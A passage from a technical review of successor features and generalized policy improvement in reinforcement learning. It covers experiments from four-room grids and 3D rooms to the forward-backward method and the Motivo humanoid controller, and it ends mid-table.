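φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ r.

Each feature is a weighted sum of base rewards, so any reward in the span of the features is one too.

Successor features then become ordinary action values. Entry j of the successor features of policy πᵢ is the value of πᵢ on base task j, and the agent can learn it from the target

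rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, πᵢ(s′)).

This target contains the reward the agent received rather than a network's estimate of a feature. The agent also trains a model of each base reward, which it later needs to infer a new task's weights, but errors in that model do not affect the action values.

The method has to evaluate every policy on every base task, so D base tasks require D² sets of action values. Four tasks need 16 sets, and 32 tasks need 1,024. Someone also has to choose the base tasks, which determine the goals the agent can represent. In return, the weights are easy to interpret. If the third base task rewards collecting hats, the third weight is how much the agent should value hats.

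### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested successor features with GPI in the four-room environment, where the agent collects or avoids objects on its way to a goal. Each run had 250 tasks of 20,000 steps, or five million steps in total. Whenever the object weights changed, the agent received a signal, stored its current successor features and began learning a new set.

Probabilistic policy reuse chooses among old policies according to how well they have scored on the current task. The agent's lead over this method could have come from successor features alone, so the researchers repeated the experiment with GPI switched off. Without GPI, the agent still started ahead of policy reuse, but eventually the two earned reward at about the same rate. The agent with GPI consistently earned more than both, which is good evidence that most of its lasting advantage came from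 combining policies.

Another version of the agent learned its own features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks. Most steps brought no reward, so the researchers discarded three quarters of those before fitting the features. The agent seemed to reach good performance faster with these approximate features than with the exact ones. The researchers suggest this is because the learned features were active across most of the map, whereas the exact ones were zero except when the agent touched an object or the goal, and so provided little to learn from.

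The method also tolerated some faults in the features. In another test, the researchers added 15 objects, in six new classes, that never affected the reward, and added random noise to every feature. Both changes reduced the return only gradually.

The four-room agents all estimated action values as linear functions of 113 inputs rather than with a deep network. Of these inputs, 100 described the agent's position, 12 recorded which objects it had collected, and one was constant.

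The second experiment in the 2016 paper used deep networks. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each. It had nine actions and a separate network for the successor features of each of its four policies. The baseline was a deep Q-network, or DQN, which received the target's coordinates as input.

The successor-feature agent quickly became nearly optimal on whichever target it was training on, while also improving on all the others, including the eight on which it never trained. However, the features were the arm's distances to all 12 targets, so throughout training the agent was learning to predict the quantities it would need in the test. The experiment shows that four policies can serve 12 goals when the designer knows all 12 in advance.

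GPI can be very sensitive to untrained networks. If the reward is minus the distance to the target, all true values are negative, while a newly initialised network gives values close to zero. GPI would then prefer the policies whose value estimates had been trained least. The researchers avoided this by using 1 minus the distance, which made all rewards positive.

### Collecting objects from first-person images

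The 2018 experiments used DeepMind Lab, a platform for 3D environments, and gave the agent images of 84 by 84 pixels instead of its position. The agent moves around a room that contains five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. It picks up an object by touching it, and another of the same type appears at a random place. An episode lasts one minute. Since a single image shows only part of the room, the network includes a memory that combines current and past observations.

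The four base tasks each rewarded one type of object. The agent had eight actions, so at every decision the network produced 32 predicted base rewards and 128 action values for four policies on four tasks. For each task, 50 copies of the agent collected experience in parallel.

After this training, Barreto and colleagues tested two versions of the agent on nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative ones and some with both. The "transfer" version learned only the weights of each new task, by regression on the rewards it received, and chose actions by applying GPI to the four stored policies. The "continual" version also learned a fifth policy for the new task and included it in GPI.

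They compared these with three agents that had the same architecture but learned each new task by Q-learning. One froze the image processing and memory learned on the base tasks, another kept training them, and the third learned everything from scratch.

The transfer version performed well almost immediately, but the learning curves cover tens of millions of steps, so it could still have spent many thousands of steps inferring the weights. On some tasks the baselines eventually caught up with it or overtook it, as one would expect if four fixed policies cannot express the best behaviour for every goal. The continual version kept the early advantage, continued to improve, and outperformed the other methods on almost all tasks.

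The researchers also recorded which policies GPI selected. On tasks with only positive rewards, the continual version mostly used the four stored policies, switching between them repeatedly, and did no better than the transfer version. On tasks with negative rewards, it increasingly selected the new, specialised policy and eventually did better than the transfer version. The stored policies had only learned to collect things, so they left room for improvement on these tasks.

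In this experiment, every test reward was a weighted sum of the base rewards, except in the test with linearly dependent base tasks described earlier. That test also used only four types of object.

### When learned features collapse

Using rewards as features requires a suitable set of base tasks. Many researchers would prefer the network to learn its own features from images, but the standard training loss then has a trivial solution. The loss penalises the difference between ψ(s, a) and its target, φ + γψ(s′, a′). If training adjusts φ as well as ψ, the network can reduce this difference to zero without learning anything about the environment. With γ = 0.9, for example, it can set every feature to 0.1 and every successor feature to 1 in all states, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.

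Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, call this representation collapse. In a fully collapsed network, every action has the same value in every state, so GPI has no basis for choosing between them. They observed collapse in a two-room grid. As training continued, the successor features of different states came to point in almost the same direction, and the agent performed poorly.

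Earlier methods prevented collapse by making the network reconstruct the image from its features, making the features orthogonal to each other, or training the features in a separate phase before the task. These methods add computation and may compete with learning the task.

Chua and colleagues replaced the standard loss with two others:

1. The first trains only the weights w, so that φ · w predicts the reward. It treats the features as fixed.
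2. The second trains the features and successor features together, so that ψ · w satisfies the usual Q-learning equation for the reward.

Constant features cannot satisfy both losses if rewards vary from state to state. It is also important to treat the features as fixed in the first loss, because if almost every step has a reward of zero, a network can predict rewards fairly well by shrinking all its features towards zero, which is another form of collapse. In the 3D environment, the agent learned noticeably worse when the researchers let the first loss change the features.

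The researchers tested the method on sequences of tasks with only images as input, using five random seeds. In grid mazes and a four-room 3D environment, the agent trained on two tasks in turn and then on both again. In a third set of tests, a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" first learned to run forward, then had to run backward or faster, or control a different body. The new method matched or outperformed DQN and the earlier successor-feature methods in the mazes, and on the simulated bodies it outperformed the methods they compared it with. The researchers also made parts of the 3D environment slippery, so that random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. When this happened with probability 0.3 or more, the other successor-feature methods failed to learn the second task effectively, while the new one still did well.

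These tests measure how quickly an agent learns a new task, not whether someone can redirect it by changing the reward weights. In the 3D environment, the first task rewarded reaching a green box and penalised reaching a yellow one, and the second reversed the two. With suitable features, reversing the signs of the reward weights would describe the second task exactly. Every agent instead trained for five million steps on each task.

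Theory also gives reason to doubt that the new losses are sufficient for GPI. For a given weight vector, minimising them does not in general minimise the standard successor-feature loss, contrary to what Chua and colleagues state. The second loss depends only on the weighted sum ψ · w, so errors in separate features can cancel. Suppose the true successor features are (3, 1) and the network has learned (1, 3). Both give the correct value of 4 under the weights (1, 1), but under (1, −1) the network gives −2 instead of 2.

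A separate non-linear network could accurately reconstruct the expected visits to each state from the successor features, so they held useful information about the dynamics. But GPI computes values as a dot product of the successor features and the task weights, and the more flexible network's success does not guarantee that this dot product will be right for new weights.

### Good training scores, bad GPI

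*Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether learned features work with GPI. The test environment, Playroom, is a simulated 3D room that the agent sees through first-person images. The agent has 46 actions and must keep holding an object while carrying it. In eight of the 32 training tasks, the agent must find an object, and in the other 24 it must place one object near another. It receives a reward only when it completes the task.

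One network learned the features, a second turned a description of each task into weights, and a third estimated the successor features of the policies for all 32 tasks. Sharing these networks avoids learning the 1,024 separate sets of action values that would be needed if the tasks' rewards were used as the features.

The researchers first evaluated the agent on its own training tasks. It either followed the policy it had learned for the task or used GPI to choose in each state among the policies for all 32 tasks. If the value estimates were exact, GPI could not do worse than the task's own policy, because the library includes that policy. A lower score with GPI would therefore mean the estimates were wrong. This makes the experiment a rare direct check of the first GPI theorem in a deep network.

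An existing design, the universal successor features approximator, did poorly, and so did a modular version of it that earlier work had tested in simple grids. Both could use GPI to find objects, but their scores fell when they used it. Neither learned the placing tasks within the available training time.

Carvalho and colleagues suspected that the problem came from predicting each successor feature as a single number. The features keep changing during training, so the size of the correct prediction changes too, and a few extreme targets can disrupt a network that minimises squared error. Their network instead assigns probabilities to bins that cover the range of possible values. If the target is 1.3 and the nearest bins are 1 and 2, for example, the network learns to give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so that their weighted average is 1.3. The same part of the network makes these predictions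 for every feature.

With this change, GPI worked on both the finding and the placing tasks. The researchers then removed parts of the design one at a time:

| Change to the design | Score without GPI | Score with GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a single number | Perfect | Very poor |
| Let Q-learning adjust the task weights | Perfect on placing tasks | Highly unstable |
| Let the weight vectors have any length | Good | Worse than without GPI |

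These results are the most worrying in this line of work for anyone who wants to steer an agent through its weights. An agent can perform perfectly on every task it trained on and still have successor features that fail when GPI compares them. Ordinary training scores would not reveal this, because each involves only one policy under its own weights. The experiments used three or four random seeds, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but a perfect score alongside a very poor one is hard to explain by chance.

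They then gave the agent longer goals that combined several training tasks and rewarded it only after it had completed all of them. For these goals, they used an option keyboard whose controller built the GPI weights at every step by adding the weight vectors of some of the 32 training tasks. They compared it with an agent that trained on all the tasks and then continued learning on the new goal, and with Distral, a method that shares knowledge between tasks through a common policy.

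All three methods performed similarly after 500 million frames, but the keyboard reached that level sooner on longer goals. When the goal was to place three objects near three others, the keyboard needed at least 100 million fewer frames than the other two methods. Without a curriculum of shorter goals, it needed over 200 million fewer frames than Distral, and the third method failed. No method did well at placing four objects near four others.

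The controller had to learn each new kind of goal from experience, so the agent could not switch to new behaviour immediately by changing the weights. Choosing weights by hand would also have been difficult. The network learned very similar weight vectors for different tasks, and a controller that could choose weights freely learned more slowly and less consistently than one that combined known vectors.

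### Updates that change their own target

A network can learn inaccurate successor features even when the designer supplies good features. The usual update treats its target as fixed, but the target includes the network's own prediction for the next state. The same parameters produce the predictions for the current and next states, so changing one may also change the other.

A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and forecasts a feature as θ in one state and 2θ in the next. The feature never occurs, so both forecasts should be 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ, which is further from 0 than the forecast. If the agent keeps training on this transition with a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 1.08. Starting from 1, θ exceeds 2,000 after 100 updates.

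Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, account for the effect on the target by following the full gradient of the squared difference between the forecast and the target. In the example, reducing θ brings the two closer together, so each update multiplies θ by 0.936. After 100 updates, θ is about 0.001.

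The full gradient introduces a different problem when the next state is random. Suppose the discounted forecast for the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Even the correct forecast for the current state, 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25 against the target. The network can reduce this error by making its forecasts for the two possible next states more alike, even though they should differ. Averaging the target over N independent samples of the next state divides the error by N, so five samples reduce it from 0.25 to 0.05.

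Shrirao and colleagues prove that a version of their method converges if the agent draws its tasks and training states at random from fixed distributions. They assume a finite world, known rewards, bounded parameters, and no exact ties between GPI's best choices in the region where learning settles. Under these conditions, the parameters approach points where the gradient is zero. The error may still be large at such a point, so convergence does not guarantee a small ε in the GPI bounds.

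The experiments compared this method with the usual update in five small environments, with four to eight tasks in each and three random seeds. The agent learned the tasks one after another. The next table gives its average return at the end, with GPI used on every task, and the remaining squared error in the successor-feature equation.

| Environment | Return, usual update | Return, full gradient | Error, usual update | Error, full gradient |
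|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms (grid) | 0.41 | 3.38 | 0.0373 | 0.0008 |
| Robot arm | 38.68 | 71.71 | 1.468 | 0.067 |
| Small maze | 23.82 | 29.54 | 0.374 | 0.055 |
| Medium maze | 21.00 | 27.10 | 0.325 | 0.048 |
| Large maze | 19.54 | 27.24 | 0.167 | 0.032 |

The full-gradient agent did better everywhere, and its training steps took about as long as those of the usual method. Its lower errors are less surprising than its higher returns, because the new method minimises the error directly. The lower errors also don't fully explain the higher returns. In the large maze, a version of the new method that trained on tasks in random order and averaged its targets earned a higher return than the usual method, even though its error was higher (0.230 compared with 0.167).

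Averaging helped when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. With a replacement probability of 0.2, averaging over five next states raised the final return from 2.92 to 3.79 in the grid and from 57.5 to 69.3 for the arm. For the arm, the researchers obtained the extra next states by having the simulator repeat the same action from the same state. A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same state, so this step would be hard to use outside simulation.

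The results suggest that the training rule caused some of the error in earlier agents, and that a better rule can remove much of that error. But the final evaluation used the same tasks as training and no new weights, so it mainly measures whether the agent still performs well on what it has learned. These agents also did not learn from images.

### What the agents had to handle

Changing a trained agent's reward weights steers it without changing the stored policies. Most of these experiments did not steer agents this way.

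| Experiment | Input | Features | Stored policies | New weights without further policy learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 2016 | Position and objects | 4 given, or learned | Up to 250 | No, the agent kept learning |
| Robot arm, 2016 | Joint angles and speeds | 12 given | 4 | Yes, 8 new targets |
| 3D room, 2018 | Images | 4 base rewards | 4 | Yes, 9 new tasks |
| Chua and colleagues | Images | Learned | No separate library | No, the agent trained on each task |
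| Carvalho and colleagues | Images | Learned | 32, in one network | No, a controller learned the new goals |
| Shrirao and colleagues | Positions or joint angles | Given | 4 to 8 | No, the test used the training tasks |

Only the 2018 experiment used images and a deep network and handled new weights without further policy learning. It shows that the basic method can work when an agent has to interpret images, which was an advance on the earlier linear estimates. But it involved four features, four policies and eight actions, and almost all of its evidence comes from rewards that the features could express exactly. The experiments with larger libraries did not meet all of the same conditions, since the 250 policies in the four-room environment used linear estimates and the 32 in Playroom needed a trained controller to pursue new goals.

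The experiments also suggest a trade-off between specifying the features in advance and learning them. Features and base rewards specified in advance have a clear meaning, so a person can write down the weights for a new goal, but someone has to anticipate which quantities will matter. Learned features avoid that work, but their weights have no obvious meaning, so a person would have to infer them from examples of the reward. GPI would also need to be tested separately, since the Playroom results show that success on the training tasks does not guarantee that GPI will work.

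## One network for a continuous family of policies

A library that stores separate successor features for each policy has no forecasts for the policies in between. For example, an agent with one policy for collecting hats and another for collecting balls cannot evaluate the best policy for collecting both until it has learned that policy. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) introduces a single network, called a USFA, that takes a description of the policy as an extra input and can therefore make forecasts for the policies in between.

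They describe a policy by the weights for which it is optimal. The code z = (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, stands for the best policy when only the first feature counts. Given a state and a code, the network returns the successor features ψ(s, a, z) for every action, and the agent can then evaluate that policy under any weights w:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

Both z and w are lists of d numbers, but z selects the policy and w defines the reward. An earlier design by Tom Schaul and colleagues, the universal value function approximator (UVFA), used one input for both purposes, so it could estimate how well the best policy for a task does on that task, but not on any other.

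Separating the two also makes training more flexible. The usual update for successor features works for any code z if the next action, a′, maximizes ψ(s′, a′, z) · z, so the agent can learn about policies it has never followed. The training tasks only determine which behaviour generates the data.

### The candidate set

When a new task w arrives, the agent needs a set C of candidate codes. In each state it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

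π(s) = argmaxₐ max_{z in C} ψ(s, a, z) · w

If C contains only w, the agent relies on the network to generalize to the best policy for the new task. If C contains the training tasks, the agent applies GPI over a library of policies for those tasks. C can also contain both, or any other set of codes.

Borsa and colleagues adapt the 2016 bound to show what is at stake. Let δ(z) be the largest error in the successor features for code z, and φ_max the length of the longest feature vector. Then

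‖Q* − Q^π‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( φ_max min_{z in C} ‖w − z‖ + ‖w‖ max_{z in C} δ(z) ).

(The paper prints the factor 2/(1 − γ) in front of the distance term only, but the theorem it cites as proof applies the factor to both terms.)

Suppose φ_max and ‖w‖ are 1, the nearest training task is 0.5 away, and the network's error is 0.01 for the training codes and 0.2 for the new one. The bracket is then 0.51 for the training tasks and 0.2 for the new code alone. If the error for the new code were 0.6, the training tasks would give the tighter bound. Using both sets gives the same bound as the new code alone, because the distance is already zero and the bound uses the larger error. The bound cannot show any benefit from adding the training tasks to the new code, although one appeared in the experiments.

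### Where each kind of generalization works

In the paper's smallest experiment, a traveller arrives in a city and wants coffee, food or both. One place has the best coffee, worth (1, 0), and another has the best food, worth (0, 1). Five other places offer mixtures, such as (0.71, 0.71), but the traveller must explore first, which subtracts 0.05 from each feature. If the weights are (0.71, 0.71), going straight to either of the first two places is worth 0.71. Exploring and then choosing the even mixture is worth 1 − 0.07 = 0.93.

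GPI with one policy for coffee and one for food never explores. After exploring, either policy would still go to its specialist, so exploring appears to be worth only 0.64. A network that is accurate for the code (0.71, 0.71) would find the better plan. Borsa and colleagues trained a USFA on only the two pure tasks, but with five random policy codes in each round of updates. The USFA quickly came close to optimal performance across about 50 mixtures of preferences. It clearly outperformed both the UVFA and GPI with the two stored policies, even though GPI had the exact successor features of those policies.

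GPI does better in another of the paper's examples. An agent can wait for a reward of 0 or take a reward of w, which ends the episode. The optimal value is w when w is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph has a sharp bend at w = 0. With one stored policy for a positive w and one for a negative w, GPI is optimal for every task. A network that fits a smooth curve through a few training tasks can get the values near the bend wrong, which can lead the agent to choose badly.

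The large experiment used the 3D room and the four training tasks from Barreto and colleagues' 2018 paper. For each update, the researchers drew 30 policy codes from a normal distribution centred on a training task, with a variance of 0.1 for each weight. Every 20 million frames, they froze the agent and tested it on new tasks for 20 one-minute episodes. They repeated the experiment ten times.

All the agents did well on the new tasks, including some with negative rewards, which they had never experienced in training. The USFA did considerably better than two UVFAs. Adding the training tasks to the new code in its candidate set clearly helped, but using both was sometimes worse than using the training tasks alone, especially when some rewards were negative. The researchers think errors in the successor features for the new code are a very likely cause. Kim and colleagues later found that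 such estimates often exceed what any policy could achieve, which makes this explanation more plausible.

When the researchers raised the variance to 0.5, the new code did much better on its own and, averaged over three runs, almost matched GPI. This makes sense given the distances. The task (1, −1, 0, 0) is 1 away from the nearest training task. Codes drawn with a variance of 0.1 typically lie about 0.6 from their centre, and those drawn with a variance of 0.5 about 1.4. The wider distribution therefore trained the network on policies much more like the ones it needed.

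### Predicting states instead of features

A USFA still needs someone to supply the features. One way to avoid this is to predict the future states themselves, as Dayan's successor representation does, since any reward that depends on the state can then be evaluated. But in a continuous world, the probability of reaching one exact state is usually zero. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, developed the mathematics for this case using the successor measure, which assigns a number to every region X of the state space:

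M^π(s, a, X) = the sum over t ≥ 0 of γ^t × P(the state after t + 1 steps is in X).

The measure of X is the expected discounted time the agent spends in X after taking action a in state s and then following π. If γ is 0.9 and the agent is certain to be in X for the next two steps and never again, the measure is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Weighting rewards by the measure gives action values, as with the successor representation.

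### The forward-backward representation

The successor measure depends on the current state, the action, the policy and every possible future state, which is too much to store directly. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, approximate it with two networks that each output d numbers. The forward network F(s, a, z) summarizes where policy π_z leads from s after action a, and the backward network B(s⁺) summarizes how an agent can reach a state s⁺. Their dot product approximates the successor measure relative to ρ, the distribution of states in the training data:

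M^{π_z}(s, a, ds⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(ds⁺)

The policy for code z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. A reward r becomes a code by averaging over the data:

z_r = E_ρ[ r(s⁺) B(s⁺) ]

If the approximation is exact, running the policy for this code is optimal:

1. The value of any policy π_z under r is the successor measure weighted by the reward, which equals F(s, a, z) · E_ρ[r B], or F(s, a, z) · z_r.
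2. For the policy with code z_r, this value is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.
3. By definition, that policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. It is therefore greedy with respect to its own values, which makes it optimal.

Training requires no rewards. The successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation, and Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, use the loss

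E[ ( F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z) · B̄(s⁺) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ].

Here s′ is the observed next state, s⁺ is an unrelated state drawn from the data, z is a random code, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes predictions at neighbouring steps agree, and the second raises the prediction for the state the agent reached. A further loss keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and on the same scale.

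Touati and colleagues show that in an exact solution of the forward-backward (FB) equation, F contains the successor features of B, up to a fixed linear transformation of B. Many attempts to learn features and successor features together suffer from collapse. The FB method avoids one form of this collapse because setting everything to zero does not satisfy its equation.

### What a short code leaves out

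Touati and Ollivier give an example in which d = 2 is enough to reach any single target. An agent on a clock face can move one hour forward, move one hour back or stay. B(s⁺) is the position of hour s⁺ on a circle of radius 1, and F(s, a, z) is the position of the hour that the move leads to. To reach 3 o'clock, the agent uses z = B(3). From 1 o'clock, the scores are cos 30° ≈ 0.87 for moving forward, cos 60° = 0.5 for staying and cos 90° = 0 for moving back, so it moves forward.

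They are not enough for every reward. Suppose the targets are 12 and 4 o'clock. Adding B(12) and B(4) gives exactly B(2), so the agent goes to 2 o'clock, halfway between them, and earns nothing. With targets at 12 and 6 o'clock, the codes cancel to zero and every move looks equally good. If rewards can depend on both the hour and the move, an exact representation needs one dimension for each of the 36 combinations. In a continuous world, it would need infinitely many.

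The paper's experiments show a milder version of this blurring. In a four-room grid with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. On a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, FB with enough dimensions matched methods designed for reaching goals. After training, it could also take on goals that those methods could not, such as reaching the nearer of two targets. To make the agent avoid certain places, the researchers subtracted a multiple of those places' backward vectors from the target's backward vector.

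In Ms. Pacman, F received the screen images but B received only the player's position, so the agent could represent rewards that depended on position, linearly or not. Restricting B's input in this way lets a designer use fewer dimensions by choosing in advance which parts of the state matter. The individual numbers in z still have no fixed meaning, because rotating F, B and z together leaves every policy unchanged. Two training runs could therefore produce the same behaviour with entirely different values of z.

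### From a library to a single policy

An FB agent normally has only one candidate, the code inferred from the reward. Touati and colleagues do the same for successor features whose φ comes from another method, fitting the reward to the features by least squares and running the policy for the resulting z. Recent systems for humanoid robots, including *CrossBFM* (2026) and *P-BFM* (2026), also turn the reward into a code and run one policy. So these methods keep the forecasts from successor features but drop the maximum over a library.

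Di Ventura and colleagues point out that linking each policy to a reward avoids a computationally intensive search at test time. It also suits robots with continuous motor forces, because a policy network can output an action directly, whereas GPI would have to compare infinitely many actions.

Some agents could not easily go back to GPI because their training loss does not cover the values it uses. Touati and colleagues train their successor features only through ψ(s, a, z) · z, the value of each policy on its own task, and found that this improves performance. GPI also uses ψ(s, a, z) · w for other weights w, which this loss does not train. FB keeps the full loss because learning B requires it, so FB can still evaluate one policy on another's task.

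Without the maximum, the agent loses the guarantee that it does at least as well as every policy in a library. An agent that runs a single policy never compares it with alternatives, so its performance depends on the network's accuracy for the new code. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the inferred code can be far from the best one even when the network already contains good policies for the task.

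In return, the agent gets a stronger guarantee under stricter conditions. If training is exact, the policy is optimal for every reward in the span of the features, which for FB is the span of B. For any other reward, it is optimal for the closest reward in the span. Touati and Ollivier also prove that if F · B is off by at most ε on average over the data, for every starting state and action, the policy's return falls short of optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is uninformative once ε reaches a third, which is an error of only about 0.3% because the predictions average 100.

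It is also unclear whether training reaches such a solution. The forward network predicts where its own policies lead, so its target changes whenever the network does. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that the resulting Bellman update does not always shrink errors, so the standard convergence proof does not apply. They also prove that whenever d is smaller than the number of state-action pairs, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the optimal values. In an environment with three states and three actions, FB still had an error of about 0.04 in its successor measure after 100,000 training steps.

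Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB also overestimates the values of actions missing from its dataset. When he removed every leftward action from the data for a simple maze, FB failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowered the values of unfamiliar actions reached both.

### Bringing back the comparison

Touati and Ollivier considered taking a maximum over codes in 2021. They proved that with an exact representation, the code for the task itself has the highest value, so the maximum adds nothing. If the representation is imperfect and the new code is unfamiliar, they suggested comparing codes close to those used in training, but they did not need this in their experiments.

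*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) restored GPI at test time. The researchers first trained an FB agent on 10 million transitions, then trained generative models that sample the states a given policy will visit. At every step, the agent compared the policy for the inferred code with 255 others drawn at random. It estimated the value of each of these 256 policies from 128 sampled states, for a total of 32,768 samples per decision. The best versions improved on the single FB policy by about 30% or more on average.

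The size of this gain shows that the single policy was well short of optimal. A maximum over FB's own estimates might not work as well, because the values behind this gain came from the separate models. The agent also gives up much of the speed that made a single policy attractive.

Zheng and colleagues get a different guarantee from a method they call one-step FB. It learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, so the target no longer moves. The agent then takes the actions with the highest values under that policy. This is ordinary policy improvement, so with exact values and a reward in the span of B, the agent does at least as well as the data-collecting policy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss plans that require several rounds of improvement. In the three-state world, its errors fell below one in ten million, although predicting one fixed policy is an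 easier problem. Across ten benchmark domains, it scored 1.4 times as high as FB on average.

### Choosing features without tasks

If nobody knows the future tasks, the features have to come from the environment's dynamics. Researchers have tried several approaches besides FB:

- Laplacian features change as little as possible from one step to the next, while staying uncorrelated with each other. On the clock face, the two coordinates of each hour are features of this kind.
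- Hilbert features, used in a method called HILP, place states so that the distance between them reflects how long it takes to travel from one to the other.
- Latent-predictive features, used in TD-JEPA, come from training a network to predict its own later features.

Touati and colleagues compared FB with ten ways of choosing features for successor features, on 13 simulated control tasks and several datasets. FB did best, and with a good dataset it reached 85% of the score of an agent trained on each task's reward. Laplacian features also did well. Features from other methods, such as contrastive learning and autoencoders (networks that compress the state and then reconstruct it), performed inconsistently.

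Later results are less clear. The table shows scores from Zheng and colleagues, averaged over eight runs, for five of the seven methods they tested. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Domain | Laplacian | HILP | TD-JEPA | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 228 | 393 | 316 | 400 | 379 |
| Half-cheetah | 125 | 116 | 185 | 271 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 462 | 352 | 461 | 246 | 645 |
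| Large ant maze | 9 | 34 | 14 | 25 | 30 |
| Moving a cube | 6 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues reimplemented all five methods because earlier studies had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. FB scored about twice as high as Laplacian features on the half-cheetah and about half as high on the four-legged robot. HILP was the best of the five at moving a cube to a goal, which fits its focus on distances. The results vary so much between tasks that a designer would have to test the methods on the robot in question.

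Good features are also not enough if the successor features built on them are inaccurate. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* reports that HILP and FB do much worse with images than with direct measurements of the state. On a task where a simulated walker has to stand, HILP's reward estimates from images still tracked the true returns, but its value estimates did so only weakly. The features could describe the task, but the successor features were inaccurate. Training the image encoder separately, to predict the effects of actions, largely fixed the problem.

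In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) studies which features are best in theory for three kinds of unknown task: those with random rewards everywhere, those with a reward at one random goal, and those with rewards of random size and sign at a few random places. Surprisingly, the same features are optimal for all three.

The answer depends on how far ahead the agent looks. When γ is close to 1, the best features capture broad patterns across the environment. When γ is close to 0, they capture fine differences between the actions available in the same state. For long horizons and deterministic dynamics, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of

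Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)*, with Δ = I − γP,

where P holds the transition probabilities under a reference policy and the star denotes the same operator for the time-reversed process. An eigenfunction is a pattern over states and actions that the operator only rescales. Laplacian features instead come from Δ + Δ*, so they combine the two directions of time before inverting. The results generally differ unless the process looks the same forwards and backwards, which is never true when velocity is part of the state. FB learns an approximation of Δ⁻¹ but doesn't combine the two directions. Ollivier suggests that Laplacian and FB features perform well because they come closest to the optimum among the methods Touati and colleagues tested.

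Ollivier assumes that the agent stays close to the reference policy, which is a strong restriction for an agent meant to pursue very different goals. Ollivier also does not provide an algorithm for learning the optimal features.

He also showed that, for random rewards everywhere or at a single goal, the average squared violation of the Bellman equation equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features. The clock has 36 pairs, so any two independent features give an error of 34, however useful they are. A designer therefore cannot use this error to choose between feature sets of the same size, and has to compare the returns of the resulting policies.

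## Results on humanoids and other large agents

The hardest test of these methods so far is controlling a humanoid, which has many joints and falls over easily. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati et al., 2025) presents Motivo, a Meta agent that controls a simulated human body by choosing 69 numbers 30 times a second. Motivo is a behavioral foundation model, an agent that trains without task rewards and then returns a policy for a new reward with no further policy training. It builds on the forward-backward (FB) method, which uses a forward network F, a backward network B and a policy code z.

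### Why the humanoid needed motion capture

On this body, FB alone averaged a return of 24 on the test rewards, compared with 152 for Motivo, and it never reached a target pose or followed a target motion. The agent had roughly learned to stand up but could not stay standing. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to its exploring only by adding random noise to its actions, which is ineffective with so many joints. METRA, a method that encourages diverse behaviour, did no better. Its agent fell over and lay still in different positions, which satisfied the diversity objective because nothing in it favoured walking.

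The researchers therefore added 29 hours of human motion capture, divided into 8,902 clips. The clips record how the body moved but not which motor commands would produce the movement. The method, FB-CPR, uses them as follows:

1. It turns each clip into a code z by averaging B over the clip's states.
2. A discriminator, D(s, z), learns to distinguish states in the clip with code z from states that the agent visits when it runs the policy for z.
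3. A second value network, Q, forecasts the discounted sum of log(D/(1 − D)). This reward is about 2.2 when the discriminator is 90% sure that a state came from the clip, and −2.2 when it is 90% sure that it did not.
4. The policy for z learns to maximise F(s, a, z) · z + αQ(s, a, z), where α is 0.01.

The first term in step 4 trains the agent to maximise the reward that z represents, and the second encourages human-like movement. Removing the first term made the agent worse at maximising rewards and at following motions. Good training data did not make up for the lack of the second term. An FB agent trained offline on all 30 million steps collected by an FB-CPR agent did much worse than FB-CPR, even with a correction for overestimated values.

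The second term also removes FB's optimality guarantee. Motivo's policies no longer maximise F · z alone, so they may be suboptimal for the stated reward even if F and B are perfect. Like other agents that run a single policy, Motivo also lacks the guarantee of generalized policy improvement (GPI). The evidence for steering it through z is therefore experimental.

### Motivo against agents trained for each task

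The main tests used 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 motion clips that the agent had not seen in training. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate agent for each reward and pose with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and reported the best of five runs. For motion tracking, they used PHC, a method designed for that purpose, and trained it separately on each clip.

| Agent | Average return on rewards | Poses reached | New motions followed |
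|---|---|---|---|
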